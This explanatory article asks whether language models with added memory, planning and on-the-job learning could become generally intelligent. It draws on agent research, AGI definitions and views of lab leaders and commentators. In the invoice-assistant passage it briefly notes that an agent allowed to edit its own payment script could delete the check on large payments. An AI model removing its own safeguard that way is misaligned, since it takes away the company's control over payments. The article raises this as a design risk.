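# Could a stronger AI model with added memory, learning and planning become generally intelligent?

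## What is being added to the model, and what would count as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with mental abilities as broad as a person's, but researchers have no agreed test for it and often mean different things by "general intelligence". Much of the current work towards it builds on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 developers have been wrapping these models in software that adds notes that outlast a conversation, tools, and a way to plan a job and check its progress. Some researchers expect a strong enough model with such additions to be generally intelligent. Others think the models must first be able to learn as they work, as people do. A third group thinks language models are the wrong foundation.

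### What a language model does, and why it keeps nothing

A language model takes in a text and computes the probability that each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary comes next. This probability is written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), where wᵢ is the token at position i. Nearly all the probability may fall on one token, such as "days" after "Payment is due within 30", or it may be spread over many, as after "She opened the". A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce answers of any length.

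The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over huge amounts of text from web pages, books and code, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more likely. To predict well, the network has to absorb grammar, facts and common procedures, which end up in the weights. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as compressed knowledge that is quick to use and easy to recombine, but loses detail, stays fixed once training ends, and is hard to inspect or correct. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine memory, reports measurements showing that a model's capacity for facts grew in line with its size and levelled off with repeated passes over the data. At that rate, memorising every fact in a public database like Wikidata during ordinary training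 looked nearly impossible.

A second round of training teaches the model to follow instructions. Developers then normally fix the weights, so the model retains nothing from one call to the next. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models "stateless" for this reason. Chat programs make the model appear to remember by sending it the whole conversation with every new message. This works as long as the conversation fits in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once.

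A model can learn something new from the text in its context window. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could infer a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A new session starts without the examples or anything the model learned from them.

Reasoning training, which spread from late 2024, improved how well models use the information in their context window. Developers have the model write out its reasoning at length before it answers. A checker then marks the final answer, and in some versions the individual steps, and reinforcement learning makes the kind of reasoning that scored well more likely. Models trained this way break problems into parts, try an approach, and go back when they find a contradiction. They can also use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one, which older chatbots, answering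 in a single pass, could not. But the reasoning is only text in the context window, so the model loses it when the session ends.

### An invoice assistant, step by step

Anything that lasts therefore has to come from outside the model or from changing its weights. The part outside the model is the scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds the model information, stores its notes, runs its tools and calls it again. Model and scaffold together make an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness", where "harness" means the scaffold.

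The best-known plan of what goes into a scaffold is CoALA, by Sumers and colleagues. It draws on older programs such as Soar, which dates from the 1980s. These programs were designed to reproduce human problem solving with large sets of hand-written rules, and they divided memory the way psychologists do. CoALA keeps these divisions but replaces most of the rules with a language model. Under this plan, an assistant that handles a company's invoices for a month would have four kinds of memory.

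| Memory | What it holds | In the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Material for the current step: the goal, the latest input, anything just looked up or worked out | The invoice now open; the instruction to pay valid invoices by their due date |
| Episodic | Records of past events | In February, Harlow Paper billed freight separately and the finance manager approved it |
| Semantic | Facts about the world and about the agent itself | Harlow's bank details and payment terms; a note that the assistant often misreads handwriting |
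| Procedural | Ways of doing things: the model's weights and the scaffold's code | A script that matches an invoice to its purchase order |

On 3 March an invoice for €3,990 arrives from Harlow Paper, but the purchase order was for €3,800. The scaffold turns the PDF into text and places it in working memory next to the goal. It then searches the long-term stores and copies in Harlow's terms and the episode from February.

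Now the model plans. It reasons that the extra €190 is probably freight and proposes three actions: pay in full, pay only the ordered amount, or ask the finance manager. It evaluates each one, noting that paying in full is quick but relies on a single precedent, while asking takes an hour. It selects the third action, and the scaffold sends the message. The manager replies that freight up to €200 is fine for this supplier. That reply is a new observation, so the cycle starts again, and this time the assistant pays the €3,990 and waits for the bank to confirm. Finally, it writes the exchange to episodic memory and the €200 limit to semantic memory. If the assistant has permission to edit its own code, it could also add the limit to the matching script, which would make the limit a skill.

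This scheme has no separate module for self-monitoring. The model monitors itself when it judges that one precedent is weak evidence, checks that the payment went through, and looks up the note about handwriting. That note is a small part of a self-model, which is information the system can use about its own abilities and limits.

By the third week, the record of all this no longer fits in the context window. The scaffold then performs compaction, replacing the long history with a summary so that work can continue. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the assistant had saved it in external memory, meaning files and databases outside the model.

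The choice of what the assistant may write to its memory matters more than it seems to. For a shop assistant that remembers its customers, Sumers and colleagues suggest letting the agent add to its record of past conversations but giving it read-only access to the stock list and its own code. They regard changes to procedures as much riskier than new notes. For example, an invoice assistant that can edit its payment script can also delete the check on large payments. However, an assistant restricted in this way cannot turn the €200 limit into a stored fact or a skill, so it has to rely on the record of a conversation.

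The other choice is how long stored information lasts. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory but faults it for treating facts and episodes the same way despite naming them separately. A fact should stay until a newer one replaces it, while an episode should fade unless it becomes a lasting pattern. If Harlow changes banks, the old account number has to be removed. In a store that keeps everything as equal notes, a search can return the old number, leading the company to pay the wrong account.

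### Storing, retrieving and getting better

Sumers and colleagues count any write to long-term memory as learning. By that definition, the assistant learned the freight rule when it saved the note. The definition is generous, because the note may not help the assistant with April's invoices.

A stored note is useful only if the scaffold can find it and its contents help with the task. A search for "delivery surcharge" may miss a note filed as "call with finance about Harlow". If the note contains only "manager approved freight", the assistant could retrieve it and still wrongly approve a €900 charge. The error rate can therefore stay the same or rise even when storage and retrieval both work. Continual learning, in the sense that matters for general intelligence, means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing earlier abilities. Evidence for it would be fewer mistakes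 on later invoices, especially ones that differ from those the assistant has already seen.

Some designs separate learning from memory storage. *MAPLE* (2026) has a learning component that extracts patterns from past interactions without changing the model's weights. The alternative, retraining the weights on the new experience, takes more computation and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

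### The agents of 2023

Most of these ideas had their first serious trial in 2023, usually with GPT-4 as the model. AutoGPT, an open-source program released that March, attracted enormous attention but did not work very well. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 split it into smaller tasks and work through them with a web browser and files. *GAIA* (2023) tests AI assistants on questions that require browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists results for the private test questions, on which people averaged 91%, GPT-4 alone scored 4%, and AutoGPT scored 5%. GPT-4 scored 14.6% when a person picked its tools for each question, so having a person make one of the loop's decisions helped much more than running the loop autonomously. By 2025 the best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reached 64.8%, but on GAIA's public questions, so the two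 sets of figures are only loosely comparable.

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. The agent chose its own tasks under a standing instruction to discover as many different things as possible, and a second copy of GPT-4 checked whether each task had succeeded. The agent saved the programs that passed in a skill library for later use. It found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the rival agents. It found 73% fewer items without the self-check, and 93% fewer when the tasks came in random order.

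Voyager's skill library is the part closest to learning. Without it, progress flattened out in the later stages. Diamond tools, the top of the game's crafting ladder, appeared in one run of three with the library and in none without. Wang and colleagues then put the agent in a fresh world with four tasks it had not met. Voyager solved all four in every attempt. The version with no library still solved eleven attempts out of twelve, but more slowly, taking 36 rounds to make a diamond pickaxe where the full version took 19. AutoGPT solved none on its own and four attempts of twelve with Voyager's library. On these tasks, stored skills mostly made a capable agent faster and partly made up for the shortcomings of a weak one, though the exact figures are unreliable with only three attempts per task. Voyager also got stuck at times, as when it set itself the task of making a copper sword, which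 does not exist in the game, or when its checker failed to recognise a success.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) tested improvement most directly. After each failed attempt, the model wrote a short comment on what went wrong, and it was shown up to three of these comments on the next try. In AlfWorld, a set of household chores in text form, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within twelve rounds, while an agent that only retried stopped improving after six or seven. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, the method scored 91%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. In a question-answering experiment that separated storage from improvement, adding a comment gave eight percentage points more than storing the previous attempt alone.

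Reflexion's notes helped when the model was good enough to write a useful one and had a decent signal of whether its attempt had worked. On WebShop, a simulated online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were no help. A weaker model, starchat-beta, scored 26% on the Python problems with or without reflection. On fifty hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding reflection without running any tests lowered that to 52%, adding tests without reflection left it at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. On a second set of Python problems, Reflexion finished slightly below plain GPT-4. The signal there was poor, since 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval.

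The Reflexion results are also limited because the agent retried the same task in the same room. They show that it could correct a mistake it had just made, but they provide little evidence of whether it would do better in a different house, which is closer to what an employer means by experience.

According to Zhang and colleagues, one badly formatted command or failed tool call could also derail everything an early agent did afterwards. The agents in their 2026 survey work in persistent workspaces, with files, logs, permissions, reusable skills and procedures for checking the final result. They have recognisably the same parts as the agents of 2023, but use much stronger models.

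### Three definitions of general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is the wrong measure, because developers can produce it with enough training examples or built-in knowledge, and the resulting system can be superb at chess but useless at everything else. On Chollet's measure, a system scores higher when a task is further from what it already knows, and lower when it needs more experience and prior knowledge to learn the task. The ARC Prize Foundation bases its tests on this idea. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

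A second approach starts from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, so the definition has support from people who disagree about much else. The paper takes ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human abilities using a century of test results. Graders then test the system on tasks for each ability. The results below are from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced both systems.

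| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

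The total score doubled between the two models, but the storage score did not change. The storage tasks are everyday ones, such as recalling the ending of a draft the user shared yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call this weakness in storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck and compare it to amnesia.

Researchers also disagree about how much a single zero should matter. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because they let a system earn points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next, and doubts that such a system could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-analyses the same scores with averages that do not let strengths make up for weaknesses. The simplest of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so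 a plain geometric mean over the ten abilities would turn GPT-5's 57% into 0%. That seems too harsh for a very useful system. But Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede that a single zero can matter a lot. They recommend publishing the whole profile because a system could score 90% and still be crippled by having no memory storage.

The third definition is economic. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that employers would notice if a system met it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish it from their own because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. That objection works against definitions based on profit, but it is weaker against OpenAI's, which is based on doing most kinds of work.

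The invoice assistant could meet one definition of general intelligence but not another. Suppose that by the end of March it makes fewer mistakes than the clerk who had the job before, and that the same agent, with other instructions, does equally well at payroll, contracts, customer complaints and most other paid work. It then meets OpenAI's definition. It may still fail Chollet's, if its skill came from training on millions of invoices and contracts. One test would be to give it a bookkeeping system that nobody has used before and count the corrected examples it needs. If a new clerk learns the system from ten examples and the assistant needs five hundred, its performance in March came from earlier training rather than an ability to learn new work quickly.

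The reverse can also happen. Another agent might learn any unfamiliar ledger from ten examples and have the full range of abilities of a well-educated adult, yet get one payment in fifty wrong over a month of work. No finance department would keep it, but it would do well by the standards of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, who deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how.

It is less clear how Hendrycks and colleagues would grade the original assistant. One of their sample tasks is to format a balance sheet to a new standard discussed earlier in the week. The bare model fails this task, but the assistant might well succeed by using its notes, and the task list alone would seem to give it credit. But Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a missing ability. Their two main examples are very large context windows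 used in place of long-term memory and database search used in place of reliable recall. They would accept an added module that keeps adjusting the weights, but a folder of notes looks more like a contortion. Sumers and colleagues instead treat a store that only the agent can write to as part of the agent, and Wikipedia, which other people can change, as part of its surroundings. By their rule the assistant's notes are its own memory, and whether a grader agrees could change the assistant's score by up to ten points.

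## The view that a strong model with added components is enough

People who hold this view can accept much of what critics say about the bare model. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), an early and detailed case for the view, Seth Herd grants that a language model alone has no goals, no memory of past events and little control over its own thinking. Herd, who modelled the brain for about 23 years before moving to AI safety, still likens current models to people with no episodic memory and very little ability to plan or keep to a goal. Such a person might be brilliant in conversation but unable to hold down a job. Herd proposes keeping the model and supplying the missing abilities through the scaffold.

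### How the parts could strengthen one another

Psychologists use "executive function" for the ways people direct their own thinking, such as choosing a goal, checking whether an answer is good enough, or noticing that they are repeating the same steps without progress. Herd points out that with an ordinary chatbot, the user does this by choosing the goal, writing the prompt, judging the reply and trying again. Programs like AutoGPT moved these tasks into software by calling the model again with scripted questions, such as whether the last step succeeded.

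1. A language model already does the quick, automatic part of thinking very well. Herd thought GPT-4 was better at it than people are.
2. Developers can add the abilities it lacks, mainly executive function, episodic memory and the use of tools and senses, with software that exchanges text with the model.
3. These abilities make one another work better, as they do in people.
4. So modest gains in several of them can produce a large gain in the whole, and a system that has them all could reach human-level general intelligence without a new foundation.

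Herd illustrates the third premise with an agent that tries to order a hairbrush and fails. Before searching its memory, the agent calls the model once more to ask which part of the task was difficult. If the checkout failed, it looks for earlier orders from similar websites. If it never found the product, it looks for occasions when a hairbrush appeared under another name. The extra call improves the search, and the search results improve the next attempt. Similarly, a planner can work in large chunks if memory keeps the detailed steps for later, and an agent that remembers which tool worked on a similar problem can start with that one. Herd has since grouped the abilities under reasoning, reflection, autonomy and learning. An agent with these abilities can store the result of a long piece of reasoning and use it to reason faster later.

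By 2023, working examples supported the first two premises, but only experiments can settle the third. Herd can cite brain research to support it for people, but a folder of text files may not help a language model in the way that the hippocampus, which retrieves past episodes, helps the rest of the brain. Herd concedes that the usefulness of one component, a routine that decides when to stop and think, is "an empirical question". In Herd's sketch, the agent scores an option by its expected reward, minus its risk, plus the time pressure. If the score is below 5, the agent predicts the outcome again and revises its estimates. If the option still looks poor, it considers another, and once time pressure passes 10 it looks for a plan that avoids the decision. Herd admits that this is probably "insanely arbitrary" but adds that people decide in much the same way.

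Some of the promised gain would occur even if the components did not improve one another. Suppose a job requires four abilities and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It would finish 24% of its jobs. Raising each ability to 80% would bring that to 41%, and raising each to 90% would bring it to 66%. Herd makes the stronger claim that better memory also raises the success rate of planning.

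The Rust experiment by Shinn and colleagues is a small example of that stronger effect, because written reflections helped GPT-4 only when it could also run tests. But with both, GPT-4 solved just four more of the fifty problems, which is weak evidence for a claim about general intelligence.

In 2023, Herd also cautioned that calls to the best models cost time and money, and that larger models might overtake the whole approach. Herd thought the additions were unlikely to turn that year's models into an AI capable of ending humanity. Herd now makes the bolder claim that adding episodic memory and executive function can make a language model into a "real" artificial general intelligence that will soon be able to outsmart people.

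### Learning on the job as a systems problem

Learning draws the most doubt of the abilities on Herd's list. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models make poor workers because they do not improve with feedback as an employee does. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied in the newsletter Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem".

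Lambert argues that human work takes an immense amount of context, and knew of nobody who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model could easily read. Everything on Lambert's blog, Interconnects, would come to about 500,000 tokens, by GPT-5 Pro's estimate. That would fit in the million-token windows that Claude and Gemini had in 2025, but not in GPT-5's 400,000. Lambert bet that if each post were tagged by topic and had figures on how well it did, a model could easily make useful suggestions for new posts. With reasoning models, good retrieval and several models working together, Lambert expected systems that "look indistinguishable from continual learning". This was a forecast about engineering, as Lambert had not tried even the simplest version, loading the archive into a model.

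The other part of the argument is that a machine doesn't have to learn the way people do. Lambert had similarly said that language models do reason, though not like humans. The comparison is with aviation, where the industry's task is to get from the Wright brothers' invention to a Boeing 737, not to build a bird.

A 737 does fly, so that comparison justifies a different mechanism but not worse results. A fairly clear test of the claim would be to give the invoice assistant every invoice, email and correction from the past two years, and see whether it handles Harlow Paper's freight charges as well as a clerk who has been in the job for those two years. It will fall short if the clerk learned things that nobody wrote down, or if the model cannot draw the lesson from so much text. Longer context windows alone help with neither problem, although a model that asks good questions could recover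 some of what is missing from the files.

Lambert also claims less than Herd does. Lambert agrees that language models without the new memory features are "hopeless" at continual learning. Models with these features may still lack the raw intelligence and autonomy that company leaders call superintelligence. Novel biological research, for example, requires skills that a model has to learn from scratch in training, because no internet-sized body of text records how to do it. Lambert has in mind jobs more like co-editing a newsletter. Lambert also sets a much lower bar than Herd does, and considers the models of 2025 already "a form of AGI".

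### What the laboratories' leaders think is missing

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has come close to Lambert's position. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) reports that in August 2025 he cited "some evidence" that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". By February 2026, he was suggesting in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that AI might not need continual learning.

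Amodei argued that two existing mechanisms together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he was not sure and allowed that "there may be gaps". The first is the broad knowledge and skill that a model gains in training, which already covers more subjects than any person knows. The second is in-context learning, which he described as like learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and Amodei saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

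The most useful exchange was about programming. Amodei reported that few complaints about Anthropic's coding agent concerned its unfamiliarity with a company's code. Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code itself is a written record of what a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support, since the model had read in one sitting what a new employee might need six months to absorb. Both can be right, because the example shows that reading can replace months of experience when the record is good, but not how many jobs keep such a record. Patel's own example was a video editor who has spent six months learning a client's taste. Amodei expected the AI to learn this by studying past interviews, the history of edits and audience reactions, and by asking Patel and the staff questions. He said one remaining obstacle was that AI could not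 yet control a computer screen reliably.

Patel also objected that models get worse as their context windows fill up, and that window sizes had barely grown in two years. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem. A model trained on short texts does worse on long ones, so the developer has to train it on long texts, then find enough memory on the chips for the intermediate results it keeps for every token it has read.

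Amodei's confidence comes from an idea Amodei wrote down in 2017, that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that keeps rewarding improvement. It depends little on a list of components. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a similar view. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) treats new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, and names no missing part that would have to come first. Pachocki adds that an AI does not have to match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them".

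Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less sure that present methods suffice. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier list of missing abilities: reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. In January 2026 Hassabis told Big Technology that "one or two more big breakthroughs" might be necessary, in areas such as continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. In an interview that April, transcribed in Korean as *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*, he said it was about equally likely that improving existing techniques would be enough or that one or two big new ideas would be needed. He also agreed with the interviewer, Garry Tan, that tidying up an agent's memories and feeding them back to an unchanged model is a stopgap.

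The disagreement is partly about what counts as AGI. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and by October 2026 he expected it within two to three years. An AI could pass Pachocki's threshold and still lack one of those abilities. All three men work for companies that sell these models, so their doubts deserve more weight than their confidence, and Hassabis's even odds are a substantial doubt.

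### From the parts to the whole

Even if developers can add each missing ability, the resulting system may still not be general, because the parts have to work together and the list of parts may be incomplete. Herd encountered the first difficulty in an earlier project, SAL, which aimed to combine two models of the brain, ACT-R and Leabra, so that researchers could swap components in and out. The implementation only replaced one of ACT-R's parts with a single vision network.

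Connecting components is easier when one of them is a language model, because notes, plans and tool descriptions can all pass between them in plain English. Herd expects this narrow channel to be adequate for much cognitive work, and it probably is for facts and instructions. It seems less adequate for skills that people struggle to put into words, such as an experienced clerk's sense that an invoice looks forged. Herd acknowledges that text files are a poor substitute for the brain's rich memories.

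Added components can interfere with each other even when they are connected properly. Herd argues that memory helps by keeping the context window short and relevant, because GPT-4 seemed to work better that way than with a full window. But a careless memory search can fill the window with irrelevant text, such as ten old invoices alongside the current one. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops or wandered off its task. Herd thought there were obvious fixes, such as asking the model whether its recent steps seemed repetitive or reminding it of the main goal. But each fix requires another call to the model and adds text to the window, and a wrong answer to the new question can interrupt work that was going well. The Rust result is a measured example of this problem, since reflection did harm until the agent could also run tests.

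Errors can also spread from one part to another, so the links that Herd relies on to multiply gains will multiply faults too. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never catches a mistake, completes a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. A checker that catches nine mistakes in ten raises that to 90%. If the checker is the same model and shares its blind spots, it may catch only half, which raises the figure to just 61%. Memory makes the problem worse, because a stored mistake can affect later tasks. If the invoice assistant records Harlow's freight limit as €2,000 instead of €200, it will reason correctly from the wrong number every month.

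The fault may also be hard to find. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, warned Transformer that when several learning systems run in parallel, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes". Liu was discussing networks that update parts of their own weights. These are harder to inspect than a folder of notes, where an engineer can at least open the file and find the €2,000.

This view could still fail because of an ability that nobody has listed. Hassabis's earlier list of gaps included reasoning in general, but by 2026 he had narrowed that to long-term reasoning and added continual learning. This may show steady progress, or it may show that developers see the next gap only after closing the last one. Liu's requirements for human-level learning include working out what problem the system is trying to solve, whereas in Herd's design the user supplies the top-level goal.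 Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* suggests that models may also lack practice in outlining and revising, because developers train them on finished texts that do not show those steps. Reasoning training has since supplied some of that practice, mainly on problems where a checker can mark the answer.

Such gaps could persist because they are hard to measure. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Amodei's main remaining uncertainty also concerns tasks whose results no one can quickly verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Amodei is almost sure that skill will carry over to them from tasks that can be checked, and says that Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over.

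Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the list of added components need not be complete if the agent can fill the gaps itself. Herd suggested that agents might search the web for software tools, read the instructions and start using them, and Voyager wrote and stored its own skills in Minecraft. This works when failure is obvious, as when an agent tries to make a pickaxe and none appears. But an assistant that pays a forged invoice may not find out for months, and until then it has no reason to look for a tool that detects forgeries.

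## The view that models must first learn on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argued that learning on the job, more than raw intelligence, is the main reason people are useful at work. They build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies as they practise. A clerk who pays a forged invoice, for example, usually hears about it and checks the next one more carefully. A language model may start out better than the average recruit, but after six months in the job the same model is no better than on the first day.

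Patel's evidence came mostly from his own experience. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast by tidying automatic transcripts, picking clips to post and co-writing essays. He rated the results five out of ten, but the bigger problem was that they didn't improve. He could reword the prompt, but he couldn't give the model the kind of general feedback he would give an editor and expect better work the following week. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, yet he still paid a person to do it. He guessed that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. One podcaster's experience is thin support for a claim about office work in general, though these were short, text-based tasks that ought to suit a language model.

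### Whether instructions can replace practice

Patel compared the problem to teaching a child the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and gives the next pupil notes on what went wrong. That pupil must then play Charlie Parker without having practised. Patel claimed that no pupil taught this way would play well, however refined the notes became.

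In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he changed the story so that the pupils write the notes themselves, which is closer to how agents now pass files from one session to the next. He thought even an endless line of pupils would fail, because at some point the experience has to go into a brain.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, was not convinced that models must first learn on the job. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he pointed out that a user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, build tools for it, and send in "the exact same student in the same mental state" as often as necessary. He was also confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. But the person writing that program would have done most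 of the learning.

Mowshowitz has a better case on one of Patel's real examples. When Patel co-wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. He then rewrote a paragraph and told the model that this was what he wanted, and its next suggestions were good. But by the end of the session, the model had lost what it had learned about his style. Mowshowitz called this a "Skill Issue", meaning the user was at fault, because Patel could save a set of such corrections and load them at the start of every session. This seems right, because the model had picked up his style through in-context learning and the same text would bring it back, whereas a saxophone pupil can't gain the previous pupil's skill by reading.

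Six months of corrections are harder to handle, because someone has to choose which ones to keep. Patel had this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at the time compacted its context into a summary about every half hour. It would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz had the same problem and suggested writing the reason in a code comment, as programmers do, though he didn't yet know whether that worked. But a comment only preserves a lesson that somebody has noticed and can put into words. Patel's human editors got better by noticing many small things about what held the audience's attention. Lambert answers in Interconnects that bigger systems will come to look as if they learn like people, but for that to happen, models would have to pick up such things from the record too.

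Mowshowitz also thought the comparison with employees was unfair because employees take so much money and time to train. Many new employees lose their employer money for years, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency. Mowshowitz asked Claude Opus for an estimate, and it answered that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little less than half of that learning on the job. Few companies put anything like this effort into adapting a model to one role, and they would probably get much more out of it if they did. This is a good argument about how useful present models could become, but it doesn't answer Patel's main point, because a system that needs an engineering project for each new job is not learning the job by itself. Mowshowitz agreed that continual learning was unsolved.

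Patel had considered having the model train itself. It could turn his feedback into practice problems with checkable answers and run reinforcement learning on them, but he thought this sounded really hard. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that people probably learn at work in much the same way. They notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Greenblatt thought models were worse at two parts of this:

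- judging their own work reliably, even while they are trying to get a good mark from that judgement
- getting a lot out of each attempt, which researchers call sample efficiency

Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree, and both were improving. Patel's podcast tasks might need only simple fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, which nobody had yet packaged as an easy feature. Greenblatt also thought that on most useful tasks something other than learning was the main obstacle. In mid-2025, models doing software work on their own still fell short of people given three hours, usually because the models got confused or handled long sequences of steps poorly.

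### What the laboratories' spending suggests

By December 2025 Patel had a second argument, which relied less on his own experience. AI laboratories were paying a supply chain of companies to build training environments, which are practice versions of tasks with a way to mark the result. The tasks might include navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that this made little sense if models were close to learning as people do, because people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use. In his view, either models would soon pick up such skills on the job, which would make the spending a waste, or AGI was not close.

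Patel's clearest example was robotics. With very little training, a person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work with them, so the hardware is good enough. Because no AI learns that quickly, developers have to go into a thousand homes to gather data on picking up dishes and folding laundry. Patel also quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared paying doctors and other experts billions of dollars for worked examples to building the old expert systems, for which programmers hand-coded specialists' knowledge.

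An obvious objection is that teaching a skill once in training is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but not for the rest of a job. He described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and the biologist has many other small tasks. Patel thought that a separate training run for each would cost more than it saved, whereas a new human colleague needs only some explanation and a little practice.

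The laboratories' heavy spending is decent evidence of what they expected from their next few models, but weaker evidence of what is possible. A company in a close race will pay for skills it can sell this year even if it expects a much better learner in two years. Some teaching in advance is also compatible with general intelligence, since people who learn well on the job still go to school first. A training environment for browsing the web seems like schooling, while one for making a consultant's PowerPoint slides seems more like a substitute for learning at work.

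The environments might help produce the ability Patel says is missing, because practice on enough different tasks could make a model quicker at learning new ones. Researchers could test this by training similar models on different numbers of environments and comparing how quickly each learns an unfamiliar task after deployment.

Patel's other evidence was that companies were not buying AI labour on the scale he would expect. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the laboratories' revenue about four orders of magnitude below what real AGI would bring in. He rejected slow adoption as an explanation because companies hire people all the time, and an AI that learned like a person would be easier to take on, since it could read a company's entire message history in minutes. Low revenue suggests that something is missing, but not necessarily learning, because companies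 would also avoid an AI that learned quickly but made too many costly mistakes. Patel partly conceded this. He expected that by 2030 the laboratories would have made significant progress on continual learning without automating all office work, and that he would then say AI needed several other things too.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees a slightly different problem. Patel interviewed him in November 2025 for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The podcast introduced the episode with the line that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike the ones they learned it from. Sutskever called this "a very fundamental thing".

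According to Transformer, Sutskever agreed with Patel about continual learning, but a system could have continual learning and still generalise badly. Suppose the invoice assistant could update its weights every night, and the finance manager tells it that €190 of freight from Harlow Paper is fine. A sensible clerk would infer that small delivery charges from regular suppliers are usually fine, and would pass a €40 pallet fee from another firm. An assistant that generalised badly would remember the Harlow rule but still query the pallet fee. The manager would have to correct it hundreds of times, even if it remembered every correction.

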